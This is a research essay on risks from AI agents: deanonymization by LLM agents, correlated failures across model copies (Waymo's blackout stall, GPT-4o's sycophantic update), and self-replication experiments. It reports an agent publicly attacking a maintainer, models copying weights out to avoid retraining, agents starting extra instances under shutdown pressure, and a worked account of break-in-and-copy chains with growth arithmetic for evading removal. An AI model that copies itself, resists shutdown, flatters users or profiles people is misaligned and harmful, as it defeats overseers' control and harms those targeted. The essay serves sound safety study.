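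In that run, the agent took longer than the experts (21 minutes per person, compared with 18) and used slightly fewer web pages (about 13, compared with 15), so its advantage came from finding more facts on each page. The experts may have left out details that seemed trivial, and a simple count gives a minor award the same weight as a family relationship. Still, a second trial on 30 volunteers from varied backgrounds gave similar results. The agent found 68 facts per volunteer, and the volunteers judged about 92% of them correct.

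The models' weights contributed almost nothing. Without web search, none of the five models tested got even 7% of its facts right. With ordinary search and reasoning, GPT-4o found about 9 facts per person at 92% accuracy. In the researchers' harness it found about 70 at the same accuracy, although it refused 30% of the requests. The harness also used repeated searching and filtering, so the comparison doesn't show how much the running list, its form of memory, contributed.

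Studies have also compared models with people at guessing private traits. In *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025), people inferred traits from invented social media profiles with an average accuracy of 36%, and every model did better. For occupation, Gemini scored 92% and people 55%. The gap was much smaller in *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), which tested guesses about people based on the adverts they had seen. The model guessed party preference correctly 32% of the time, and humans 25%.

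An agent has already used this kind of research against a real person. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting library Matplotlib, rejected code that an agent had submitted. The agent then researched him and published a personal attack, according to Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, an opinion piece. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a platform that gives agents persistent memory, but a programmer could have done the same with a search engine in an evening.

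### Identifying people in bulk

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, summarised each user's posts and asked an agent with web search to identify the user. The agent named 226 of them correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, and cost matters more when the target is thousands of people.

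At that rate, someone could try to identify the people behind 10,000 accounts for $10,000 to $40,000. Lermen and colleagues say that a human investigator could need hours to identify one person, though they didn't time any investigators. At three hours each, 10,000 accounts would take one investigator about fifteen years of full-time work. Lermen and colleagues think the models use the same clues that a skilled investigator would and have mainly made the work cheaper.

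The researchers acknowledge that most pseudonymous accounts would be much harder to identify than those in their sample, whose owners linked to their LinkedIn profiles and so weren't trying to hide. In a more realistic trial, the agent worked from partly redacted interviews with scientists about their work and identified 9 of 33, as far as the researchers could verify by hand. If the error rate from the Hacker News test held for 10,000 accounts, the agent would also attach the wrong name to about 740 of them.

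Lermen and colleagues also built a cheaper matching system and used it to look for 987 LinkedIn users among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. It found 45% of them at a setting where 99% of its matches were correct. An older technique that doesn't use language models found 0.1%. At a looser setting, where 90% of matches were correct, increasing the pool from 1,000 accounts to 89,000 only reduced the share of users found from 68% to 55%. However, everyone the system searched for was in the pool. In practice many people wouldn't be, so more of its matches would be false.

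Another of their tests shows how much old posts matter. The researchers split Reddit users' comments about films into two profiles and tried to match them. They could match 3% of users who mentioned only one film in both profiles, and 48% of those with ten or more films in common (again with 90% of matches correct). The memory used here is mostly the website's archive, which existed before the agent, and the agent makes it easier to read.

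Chen, Zhang and colleagues describe AI search services that still showed people's details, including phone numbers, after those people had deleted the original posts.

### Passing the work to a successor

Retention could also let a harmful project continue after the instance working on it stops, because another instance can resume from the first one's log. Agents exchanged messages and files during the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, so they have the means to hand over work. Measurements of how well one instance takes over from another are harder to find.

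As a rough estimate, if a job depends on ten facts and each has an independent 74% chance of being in the memory file, as in the best result in the table, all ten will be there only about 5% of the time. This figure is probably too low for an agent that writes a careful handover note or keeps its whole log, and a successor can often rediscover missing facts. But the successor may also inherit a false entry and waste days on it.

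A human project can also survive the loss of a worker if the files are in order, but the new person has to learn the job, which a copy of the model does not. Ending an agent's project requires stopping the process and also deleting the files, or at least cancelling the passwords they contain.

The recall claim holds only for storage. An agent's files keep exact text for as long as anyone wants, and another instance can pick them up with almost no effort. No store gives complete recall, but that hardly matters for many kinds of misuse. Someone who wants to expose thousands of people can accept that the agent misses a third of them. Memory lapses are a bigger obstacle to long projects, where one lost detail can undo weeks of work.

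## Tests and fleet failures: do copies go wrong together?

When a clerk misreads an ambiguous form, the clerk at the next desk may well read it correctly. Two instances of one model have the same weights, so they are equally likely to misread the form. If the chance of misreading it is close to 100%, nearly all of a thousand instances will make the mistake.

In practice the instances differ, partly because the serving software usually picks each token at random from several likely ones. Two runs on the same text can diverge at a single word and produce different results. The instances also have different instructions and histories, so they rarely process exactly the same text. Two instances that handle refunds for different shops may both be prone to errors with leap years and still fail on different days, unless the date is 29 February, which could trigger the error in both at once.

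### The arithmetic of shared failures

Suppose *n* instances each fail with probability *p* on a given day, and the failures of any two have correlation *r*. At *r* = 0, one instance's failure makes another's no more likely. At *r* = 1, either all of them fail or none do. Then:

expected number of failures = *np*

variance = *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

The expected number doesn't depend on *r*, but the variance does, because every pair of instances adds to it. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which measures how far a day's count typically is from the average.

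Take 10,000 instances, each with a 0.1% chance of failing. The expected number of failures is ten a day in every row of this table:

| Correlation *r* | Standard deviation | A simple pattern with this correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | About 10 failures every day |
| 0.001 | 10 | About 20 failures on half of all days |
| 0.01 | 32 | About 110 failures on one day in 11 |
| 0.1 | 100 | About 1,000 failures on one day in 100 |
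| 1 | 316 | All 10,000 fail on one day in 1,000 |

Other patterns could have the same correlations, and real failures would be messier. But if failures were independent, a day with thirty or more would come less than once in a million days, while in the pattern for *r* = 0.1, a day with a thousand comes about every three months. Copying a model can make very bad days much more likely even if it doesn't raise the average harm.

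The formula multiplies *r* by the number of instances, so even a tiny correlation matters in a large fleet. A correlation of 0.001 hardly changes the spread for twenty instances but more than triples it for ten thousand. Testing agents one at a time would not reveal the correlation. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) discusses whether a fleet could exceed the losses a bank can tolerate even when each agent looks acceptable alone. This arithmetic shows that it could.

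The correlation *r* depends on how much *f*, the chance that any one instance fails under the day's conditions, varies from day to day. If all the instances face the same conditions and otherwise differ only at random, then *r* = Var(*f*)/[*p*(1 − *p*)], where Var(*f*) is the variance of *f* across days. If *f* never changes, *r* is zero even though the weights are identical. Failures are correlated only when something changes *f* for many instances at once. A city-wide power cut can do this by putting them all in the same unusual situation, and a faulty update can do it by changing the software they all run.

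### Many decision makers with one algorithm

Economists and computer scientists studied shared algorithms, under the name "algorithmic monoculture", before AI agents were common. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that many decision makers sharing an algorithm can do worse overall than if each used their own judgement, even when the algorithm is more accurate and there is no sudden shock.

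For example, suppose two firms use the same algorithm to rank job applicants. The first firm hires the top applicant, and the second has to take the next one on the same list, which contains the same errors. If each firm had used its own recruiter, the second recruiter might have spotted someone the first one underrated. Each firm may still prefer the algorithm because it is more accurate than a single recruiter, so both adopt it and the average hire gets worse.

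The size of this loss depends on the market. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in one model of hiring and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. But an average can hide what happens to individuals. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani and colleagues considered applicants whom every firm rejects. They found that sharing training data reliably made systems more alike in how they treated people, but results were mixed for systems built on a shared foundation model (a general model that developers adapt to particular tasks).

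Hiring decisions in these models happen once, but agents that act repeatedly can also change the situation they all face next. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) studies language-model agents in simulated financial markets, where correlated trades move a shared market and errors can build up.

### How alike the runs of one model are

The closest thing to a direct test of copies is running one model on the same task several times. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. They used 165 general tasks, such as web research, and 26 customer service tasks, such as changing a booking. Where they could, they turned off random sampling, which left only small numerical differences caused by things like server load.

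Each task's consistency score was (2*s* − 1)², where *s* is the share of its five runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if all five runs end the same way, and 0.04 if three succeed and two fail. Consistency was low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models were also sensitive to rewording, so "end my plan" might work where "cancel my subscription" didn't.

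Copies of these agents would therefore often get different results on the same job, which makes correlated failure less of a worry. Experiments on self-replication have found that runs of one model can differ even in whether they refuse. But the score covers only success and failure. Runs that fail could still fail in the same way, and Rabanser and colleagues found that runs were more alike in the kinds of action they took than in the order in which they took them.

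Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the shared part of a model's errors from the random part:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the lean towards a wrong answer that remains after averaging over many runs, and variance is the scatter between runs. The researchers sampled at least 30 answers per question from models including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, on tasks from science questions to repairing software. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of error that came from variance.

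They also averaged several answers from o4-mini to the same science question. Averaging *E* answers cut the variance to about 1/*E* of the original and left the bias unchanged, which matches the correlation formula. Combining answers from more copies therefore reduces random mistakes but not the mistakes the copies share.

Hägele and colleagues take their results to mean that advanced AI will more often cause something like an industrial accident than consistently pursue a wrong goal. If so, copies working on long tasks would tend to go wrong in different ways, and misaligned copies would find it harder to arrive at compatible aims without contact. I put limited weight on this for current agents, because the models tested date from 2025 and larger ones were more consistent on easy questions. The researchers also expect bias to dominate when developers train a capable model towards a badly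 specified goal.

Open-ended questions have no right answer, so researchers have measured how similar the answers are. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 requests, such as writing a slogan. They scored how close two answers were in meaning, using software that turns each text into a list of numbers. Unrelated answers scored 0.1 to 0.2. One model's answers to the same request averaged above 0.8 in 79% of cases, even with highly random sampling.

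In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that two answers to the same request will look similar because they share a topic and a format. They found that 20% to 32% of such pairs score above 0.8 even when the two answers express different ideas. The pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. Neither team collected human answers to the same requests, so it isn't known how much more repetitive the models are than people.

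### How alike different models are

Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. About 80% of the answers compared time to a river, even though no two of the models have the same weights. A company that mixes suppliers to avoid using copies may therefore get less variety than it expects. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the average similarity between answers from different models was 0.71 to 0.82, close to the similarity between answers from a single model.

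Multiple-choice questions give a cleaner measure because two models that are both wrong can still choose different wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public collections of test results. In the first, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. In the second, which covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

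Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between them.

These rates measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both have failed, so they are not values of *r*, which describes how often the models fail together. People might also agree on a tempting wrong option, but Kim and colleagues had no human answers for comparison.

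AI models' forecasting errors seem to be more correlated than people's. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically found in earlier research on human forecasters. Part of any such correlation comes from the measure, because all forecasters are judged against the same outcome. If two people answered 50% to every question, their errors would be perfectly correlated. The people in the earlier research also answered different questions from the models, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

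Shared errors weaken the usual remedy of asking several models and taking the majority answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Including weaker models would lower the vote's accuracy even without shared errors, but models that failed on a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. Counting providers may overstate how diverse a group of models is, according to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026).

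Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which twenty firms each interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. If the firms ranked people independently and at random, about 0.3% would get no interview (0.75 to the 20th power). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all twenty used the same ranking, 75% would get none. So mixing models helped a good deal in this market, even though their errors were far from independent.

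### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark while Waymo's driverless taxis were on the road. The taxis' driving software is a different kind of system from a language-model agent, but the cars shared the same protocols. Waymo later had to answer a regulator's questions about what happened.

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes it asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go, then waits for the reply. Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its vehicles had operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. The first lights failed around noon but caused no notable trouble for hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, replies slowed, and some cars sat at intersections.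 Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

At 5:46 pm the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine, and the texts continued for three hours, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026). KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's line for first responders. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

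SFCTA says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which doesn't fit with 829 vehicles. Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, so SFCTA's figure probably refers to stops. Some of those stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest.

The cars also got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Most crossings therefore succeeded, even though the cars followed the same protocols and faced the same event. The worst problem was the queue for remote help. If, to use invented numbers, the remote staff could answer 10 requests a minute and 12 arrived, then after an hour 120 cars would be waiting and the next one would have to wait 12 minutes. If the same requests had come from different cities on different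 days, the staff could have answered them with little delay.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode a failure of operational management, not software (Fortune, 2025). That seems right about the individual cars. Waymo had introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution during its early deployment. The rule suited a small fleet but became a bottleneck as the fleet grew. Stalled cars also blocked each other, and a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that such a jam is hard to untangle if remote staff handle each car separately.

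Human taxi drivers would have made mistakes in the dark too, but they wouldn't all have been waiting for responses from the same central service. Nobody has measured how much of the evening's congestion the robotaxis caused, and at a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic. The harm could be greater in an earthquake or a large fire, when hundreds of robotaxis could be frozen on the streets, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) noted.

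Waymo ended the disruption by telling the cars to pull over and bringing them back to its depots in waves. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out. As a lasting fix, it later gave the whole fleet information about regional blackouts so that the cars would need to request help less often. It also set up an alert for sudden rises in requests.

### A ChatGPT update that flattered its users

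The second case involves GPT-4o in ChatGPT, a chatbot rather than an agent, so any harm came through what people believed or did after reading its answers. But a single update changed the behaviour of a model that a vast number of people used, without any outside event such as a power cut.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the problem was clear by Sunday. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that go with every conversation, to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users could therefore have had the faulty version for up to five days, though the worst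 sycophancy probably ended after three or four.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. This figure covers all users, not only those who received flattering answers. OpenAI listed mental health and emotional over-reliance among its concerns but did not say how many people were harmed.

OpenAI's early explanation is that several changes, each of which had looked useful, together weakened the main training signal that had kept flattery in check. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Stored memories of a user made the flattery worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that they did so broadly.

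Before the release, OpenAI got good results from automated tests and a small user trial. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead. Testing a few conversations for sycophancy could have exposed the fault, because the same weights produced every conversation. The Waymo backlog arose only because hundreds of cars relied on one overworked group of people, so testing a single car could not have revealed it.

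### One correction for every copy

The similarity between copies that spreads a fault also lets a developer remove it everywhere at once. To change how ten thousand clerks do their work, a company has to retrain each of them, and some will misunderstand or forget. OpenAI reduced the sycophancy across ChatGPT in one night by editing a piece of text.

How much this helps depends on how quickly the harm accumulates. As a rough guide:

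harm before the correction = *n* × *h* × (*D* + *F*)

Here *n* is the number of instances, *h* the harm each does per hour, *D* the hours until somebody detects the fault and *F* the hours needed to fix it. Suppose 10,000 instances each answer 20 customers an hour and give 1% of them a wrong price. That makes 2,000 wrong prices an hour. If staff notice and correct the fault within two hours, 4,000 customers get a wrong price. If they take four days, roughly as long as it took with GPT-4o, 192,000 customers do.

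A large fleet can make faults quicker to detect. If a fault appears once in 100,000 tasks, one worker who does 20 tasks a day might not meet it for twenty years, whereas 10,000 instances working at the same rate would meet it about twice a day. The developer still has to collect the reports and recognise that they describe the same problem. Faults that look like good service, or that an agent conceals, can go unreported for longer.

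Some harm is complete before anyone can react. For example, 10,000 payment agents could misread a new account format and each send one irreversible transfer to the wrong place within a minute of midnight. Even an excellent support team would hear about it too late, and a correction would only protect the next round of payments.

A correction also reaches the copies by the same route as a fault. OpenAI meant its April update as an improvement, and releasing it quickly spread the problem. The usual precaution is to release a change in stages. If only 100 of the 10,000 payment agents receive the new format on the first night, at most 100 transfers go astray, and the staff have until the next stage to find out why. Staging works only if the staff measure the right thing, as OpenAI's small trial showed. It also can't help with a power cut, which affects every car in the area whether or not the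 company is ready.

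## Experiments on self-replication

A developer can correct every copy of a model at once only while it controls the machines running them. If an agent set up a working copy on somebody else's server, that copy could keep running after the developer had fixed or shut down the original. Researchers have been testing for several years whether agents can make such copies.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, distinguish propensity, which is whether an AI system tries to copy itself, from capability, which is whether it succeeds if it tries. Most experiments measure capability by telling the agent to make a copy, so they say more about misuse than about misalignment. In general terms, self-replication has four stages:

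1. The agent gains control of a machine, for example by renting one or breaking into one.
2. It moves the weights and the harness to that machine.
3. It starts the model there and checks that it responds.
4. The new copy repeats the process on another machine.

Many studies of "self-replication" cover only some of these stages, so their success rates aren't comparable.

### Tests that gave the agent access

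*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) tested two models. A successful copy had to do everything the original could and keep running separately from it. The same group then tested 32 models in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). They gave each agent the login details for a second simulated machine, told it to replicate itself there, and left it alone for up to two hours. The agent had to work out the procedure itself, and the researchers had deliberately left some necessary software off the installation list.

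Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and the best two each succeeded in seven. One model with about 14 billion weights, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in three. All the models had published weights. An agent that relies on a model on OpenAI's servers can copy only its harness, so both the original and the copy would stop if OpenAI turned the model off.

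OpenAI and Google DeepMind had concluded from their tests that their models posed little risk of self-replication. Pan and colleagues suspect that those tests didn't bring out everything the models could do. Their harness made the model write down the information it had, what it still lacked and its next three steps before every action. But they provided the machine, so the model didn't have to do most of the first stage.

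In *SOCK*, Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) gave eight models five tasks each, and the models passed 26 of the 40 (65%). The hardest copying task only required the agent to put its code or program file on a neighbouring simulated machine. The agent did not have to copy any weights or run anything there afterwards, so the 65% is not directly comparable with the 70% that Pan's best models achieved.

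The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built RepliBench, a set of tests that covers obtaining weights and processors, installing a model on those processors, and keeping access. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task groups. This standard is lenient because an agent with a 7% chance per attempt would meet it.

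AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives results over time for 11 of the 20. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models did so more than 60% of the time. They did best at simplified tasks that involved getting money and processors, and worse at installing a model and keeping access to the machine.

A real attempt would need every stage to work in sequence. If an agent had an independent 60% chance of completing each of four stages, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. AISI thought that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it added that even a perfect score wouldn't necessarily mean that a model could replicate, or would try to without being told to.

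### A test that included the break-in

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, published an experiment with more than 1,000 trials. They believe it was the first in which an AI model broke into a machine and then copied itself there.

In a typical trial, the agent ran on one simulated machine, and a second machine ran a web application with a deliberate weakness. The researchers used a single prompt to name the target and tell the agent to break in and install a copy of the model and harness, then gave no further help. They counted the trial as a success if the new copy answered a request, whether or not it went on to attack another machine.

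Agents running on Qwen models, whose weights Alibaba publishes, copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT agents couldn't do this because their weights stay on company servers, so they instead installed Qwen3.5-122B, which is about 119 GB. Their results therefore measure whether they can break in and set up a smaller model, not whether they could escape from Anthropic or OpenAI.

These are the results for the first target:

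| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
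| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The rates that Air and colleagues emphasise exclude refusals. That makes sense for misuse of published models, because a user can retrain the model to stop refusing. For GPT-5.4, excluding refusals raises the rate from 15% to 33%. The samples are also small. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4's 33% runs from about 20% to 50%, so its tie with Qwen3.6-27B is only approximate. The difference between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, released nine months apart, is much too large to be due to chance.

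Most of that improvement was in the steps after the break-in. Leaving out refusals, Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs, Opus 4.5 in all 37 and Opus 4.6 in 35 of 36. But Opus 4 copied the weights in only eight runs and got two copies working, while Opus 4.5 copied them in 32 and got six working. So the rise from 6% to 81% mostly reflects better system administration, and the target was too easy to reveal much about differences in hacking ability. Installing a model was one of the stages AISI had found hardest in 2025, and models quickly got better at it, at least in this simple setting.

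Qwen3.5-122B gained control in 30 of the 47 runs in which it didn't refuse, but it produced only nine working copies. After breaking in, the agent started a helper with a fresh context window to do the copying, and most of the runs that failed after the break-in did so around this handover. Air and colleagues attribute the later failures mainly to full context windows and file transfers that ran out of time.

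### Refusals and chains of copies

With the same weights, Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62% of runs against the first target, in none of 114 runs against a second and in 78% of 421 runs against a third pair of targets. Air and colleagues used 22 versions of the instructions, so the differences aren't purely random. They found that describing the task differently could get around a refusal.

Refusals would still slow a chain of copies, because a copy that refuses makes no further copies. To test the later links, the researchers saved the state of a machine after a successful copy and started new runs from it. Excluding refusals, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of these runs at the second link and 6% at the third. If the links were independent, multiplying these rates by the first link's rate would give about a 0.1% chance of three successful copies in a row. Including refusals lowers the success rate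 at the third link to 1.4%.

A second experiment ran a full chain of self-replication across four rented machines in Canada, the US, Finland and India. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first machine. The model broke into the second machine, installed a copy of itself there and passed on the prompt. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy did the same to the fourth. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. The researchers then stopped it, although the last copy was working and could have continued.

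This chain shows that an agent can repeat the whole process without help, but one success doesn't establish a success rate. If each link succeeded 33% of the time, as in the single-target runs, three in a row would succeed about 4% of the time. The researchers also made each copy's next target available under the same name, so no copy had to search for a victim.

In some runs the agent downloaded the weights from the public site Hugging Face instead of copying them from its own machine, though nobody had suggested this. An agent that runs on a published model may therefore be able to replicate by sending little more than its harness and instructions.

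### Do agents copy themselves without being told to?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested 21 models without mentioning copying in the instructions. Each agent ran as an online service on a cluster of machines, with access to Kubernetes, a tool for running many instances of a service. In one task, the agent had to keep its response time and queue healthy as requests increased. The usual solution is to start more instances, so the researchers measured how often an agent started more than the job needed.

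Qwen-2.5-72B started more instances than it needed in all ten runs, for a total of 66. Claude Sonnet 4 never did, and started 20. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half the models have a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. That seems too strong, because the instances stayed on a cluster that the agent was there to manage, and the Claude and GPT instances didn't contain the models' weights, since those models ran elsewhere. Starting six instances when two would do wastes money, but it is far less serious than escaping.

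In a harder task, an automatic process shut down instances while the agent tried to keep its service available. Claude Sonnet 4 now started too many instances in nine out of ten runs. But the instructions had made continuous service its mission, so it may have started the extra instances to pursue that goal rather than from any wish to survive.

Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing survival by changing the first task. When they told agents not to consume the cluster's resources, OpenAI's o4-mini started an instance in two of ten runs, down from nine. When they added that a failing agent would be shut down and replaced, it started one in three of ten. They interpret this as survival pressure weakening the restriction, but the evidence is one extra run. They also write that the Claude models obeyed the restriction perfectly, but their table shows Claude Sonnet 4 starting instances in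 all ten runs.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reported results for the shutdown task in February. Both papers come from the same laboratory, and nearly all the figures are identical for the models they have in common, so this isn't independent confirmation. The February paper also reports results for other models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which started 90 instances in ten runs but escaped the shutdowns in only two of those runs.

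The two papers give the same results for Qwen3-32B with and without step-by-step reasoning, but assign them to opposite versions. This matters because Zhang and colleagues claim that reasoning reduces excess copying. Their risk score multiplies the copying success rate by the average of two numbers: the rate of excess copying and a measure of total copies, which is at most 1. They list a 40% rate of excess copying for the version without reasoning, which allows a score of at most 0.70, yet they give it 0.85. Liu and colleagues' assignment fits the scores and also supports the claim about reasoning, though with only ten runs per version.

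Other experiments have given agents a stronger reason to copy themselves. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Greenblatt and others, who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model copied its own weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. Pan and colleagues also saw an agent that was working on an unrelated task copy itself after it learned of a planned shutdown.

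Some models will copy themselves when copying is useful for a goal they have, but there is little evidence of a general tendency to do so. AISI has reported no spontaneous attempts in its tests, according to Air and colleagues, who think this could change as developers train agents for longer tasks, since an agent that stays running is more likely to finish a long job.

### When copies would multiply

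Suppose each copy produces *R* working copies on average before somebody removes it. The population grows only if *R* is more than 1, as with an infectious disease. In the simplest case:

*R* = *p* × *a*

Here *p* is the success rate per attempt, and *a* is the number of attempts a copy makes before its removal. At Opus 4's rate of 6%, a copy needs 17 attempts for *R* to exceed 1. At 19%, it needs 6, and at 33% it needs 4. Opus 4.6 would need 2 at 81%, but the copies it makes in this experiment are of Qwen3.5-122B, so Qwen's lower rate applies from the next generation on.

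Small changes in *a* greatly affect the number of copies. At a 33% success rate, four attempts give an *R* of 1.33, and one agent leads to an average of about 18 new copies in the tenth generation. Two attempts give an *R* of 0.67, and the expected total across all generations is three agents, including the original. Even with four attempts, bad luck, mostly early on, would end about 43% of chains that start from one agent.

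Air and colleagues say one replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. Ten days is enough for 240 one-hour attempts, which would give an *R* of about 14 at a 6% success rate. Even an agent as weak as Opus 4 could spread if easy targets were plentiful, so its spread depends heavily on how many suitable targets it can find.

### Why laboratory rates overstate growth

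In the experiments, every target had the processors needed to run the model. Qwen3.6-27B needed one data-centre processor, which costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent, and few servers on the internet have one. The largest published models need many more (Lambda serves Kimi K3 on 16), so the fewest servers would be able to run the most capable copies. The number of machines that could host a copy is likely to grow as smaller models improve, and Air and colleagues think the two smallest models that succeeded could already fit on consumer hardware.

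The targets were also easy. Each had a simple weakness and none of the usual defences, such as a system that detects intruders. Getting into the web application gave the agent a direct route to the whole machine, which is rare in practice. The agent also knew which machine to attack, whereas Air and colleagues expect that finding suitable and vulnerable machines would be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

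The growth formula can include this search:

*R* = *n* × *q* × *p*

Now *n* is the number of machines a copy examines before it is removed, and *q* is the share that are suitable and vulnerable. Suppose, as an invented example, that one machine in a thousand qualifies. A copy with a 33% success rate would then have to examine more than 3,000 machines, on average, to make one new copy. Software could scan that many quickly, but the scanning might attract attention.

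Copies with the same weights would also tend to fail on the same systems, so 17 attempts may be equivalent to far fewer independent ones.

Defenders would also react. When an owner repairs a weakness, *q* falls for every copy, and the copies use up targets as they spread. A 119 GB transfer and a suddenly busy processor are noticeable. But companies that work with AI routinely move large files and start models, so replication could be hard to detect on the machines that suit it best.

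However, the success rate *p* could be higher than in these tests. Air and colleagues used general-purpose harnesses and didn't train any model for the task, and developers have released stronger models since. Some attackers also have easier options, such as self-spreading prompts, which copy text rather than a model and so don't need a machine that can run one.

### The rogue replication scenario

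In 2024 METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do without help, described "rogue replication" as a separate threat, in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. Such agents might not need to break into computers if they could pay for processors. A copy on a machine that rents for $1 to $2 an hour would have to earn $24 to $48 a day to keep running, and more to pay for a second copy.

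Renting machines avoids the shortage of vulnerable ones, and AISI found that models were best at simplified versions of getting money and processors. But a cloud provider can check who is paying and close the account. A bigger population of copies could do more work and earn more, but would also leave more accounts and payments to trace.

Air and colleagues warn that once an agent has spread, there is no single off switch and defenders must disable every copy. That is true for removing the agent completely, but to stop its growth, defenders only have to keep *R*, the average number of new copies each copy makes, below 1. At a 33% success rate, cutting each copy's attempts from four to two would be enough. A few hidden copies might still persist for a long time and do harm.

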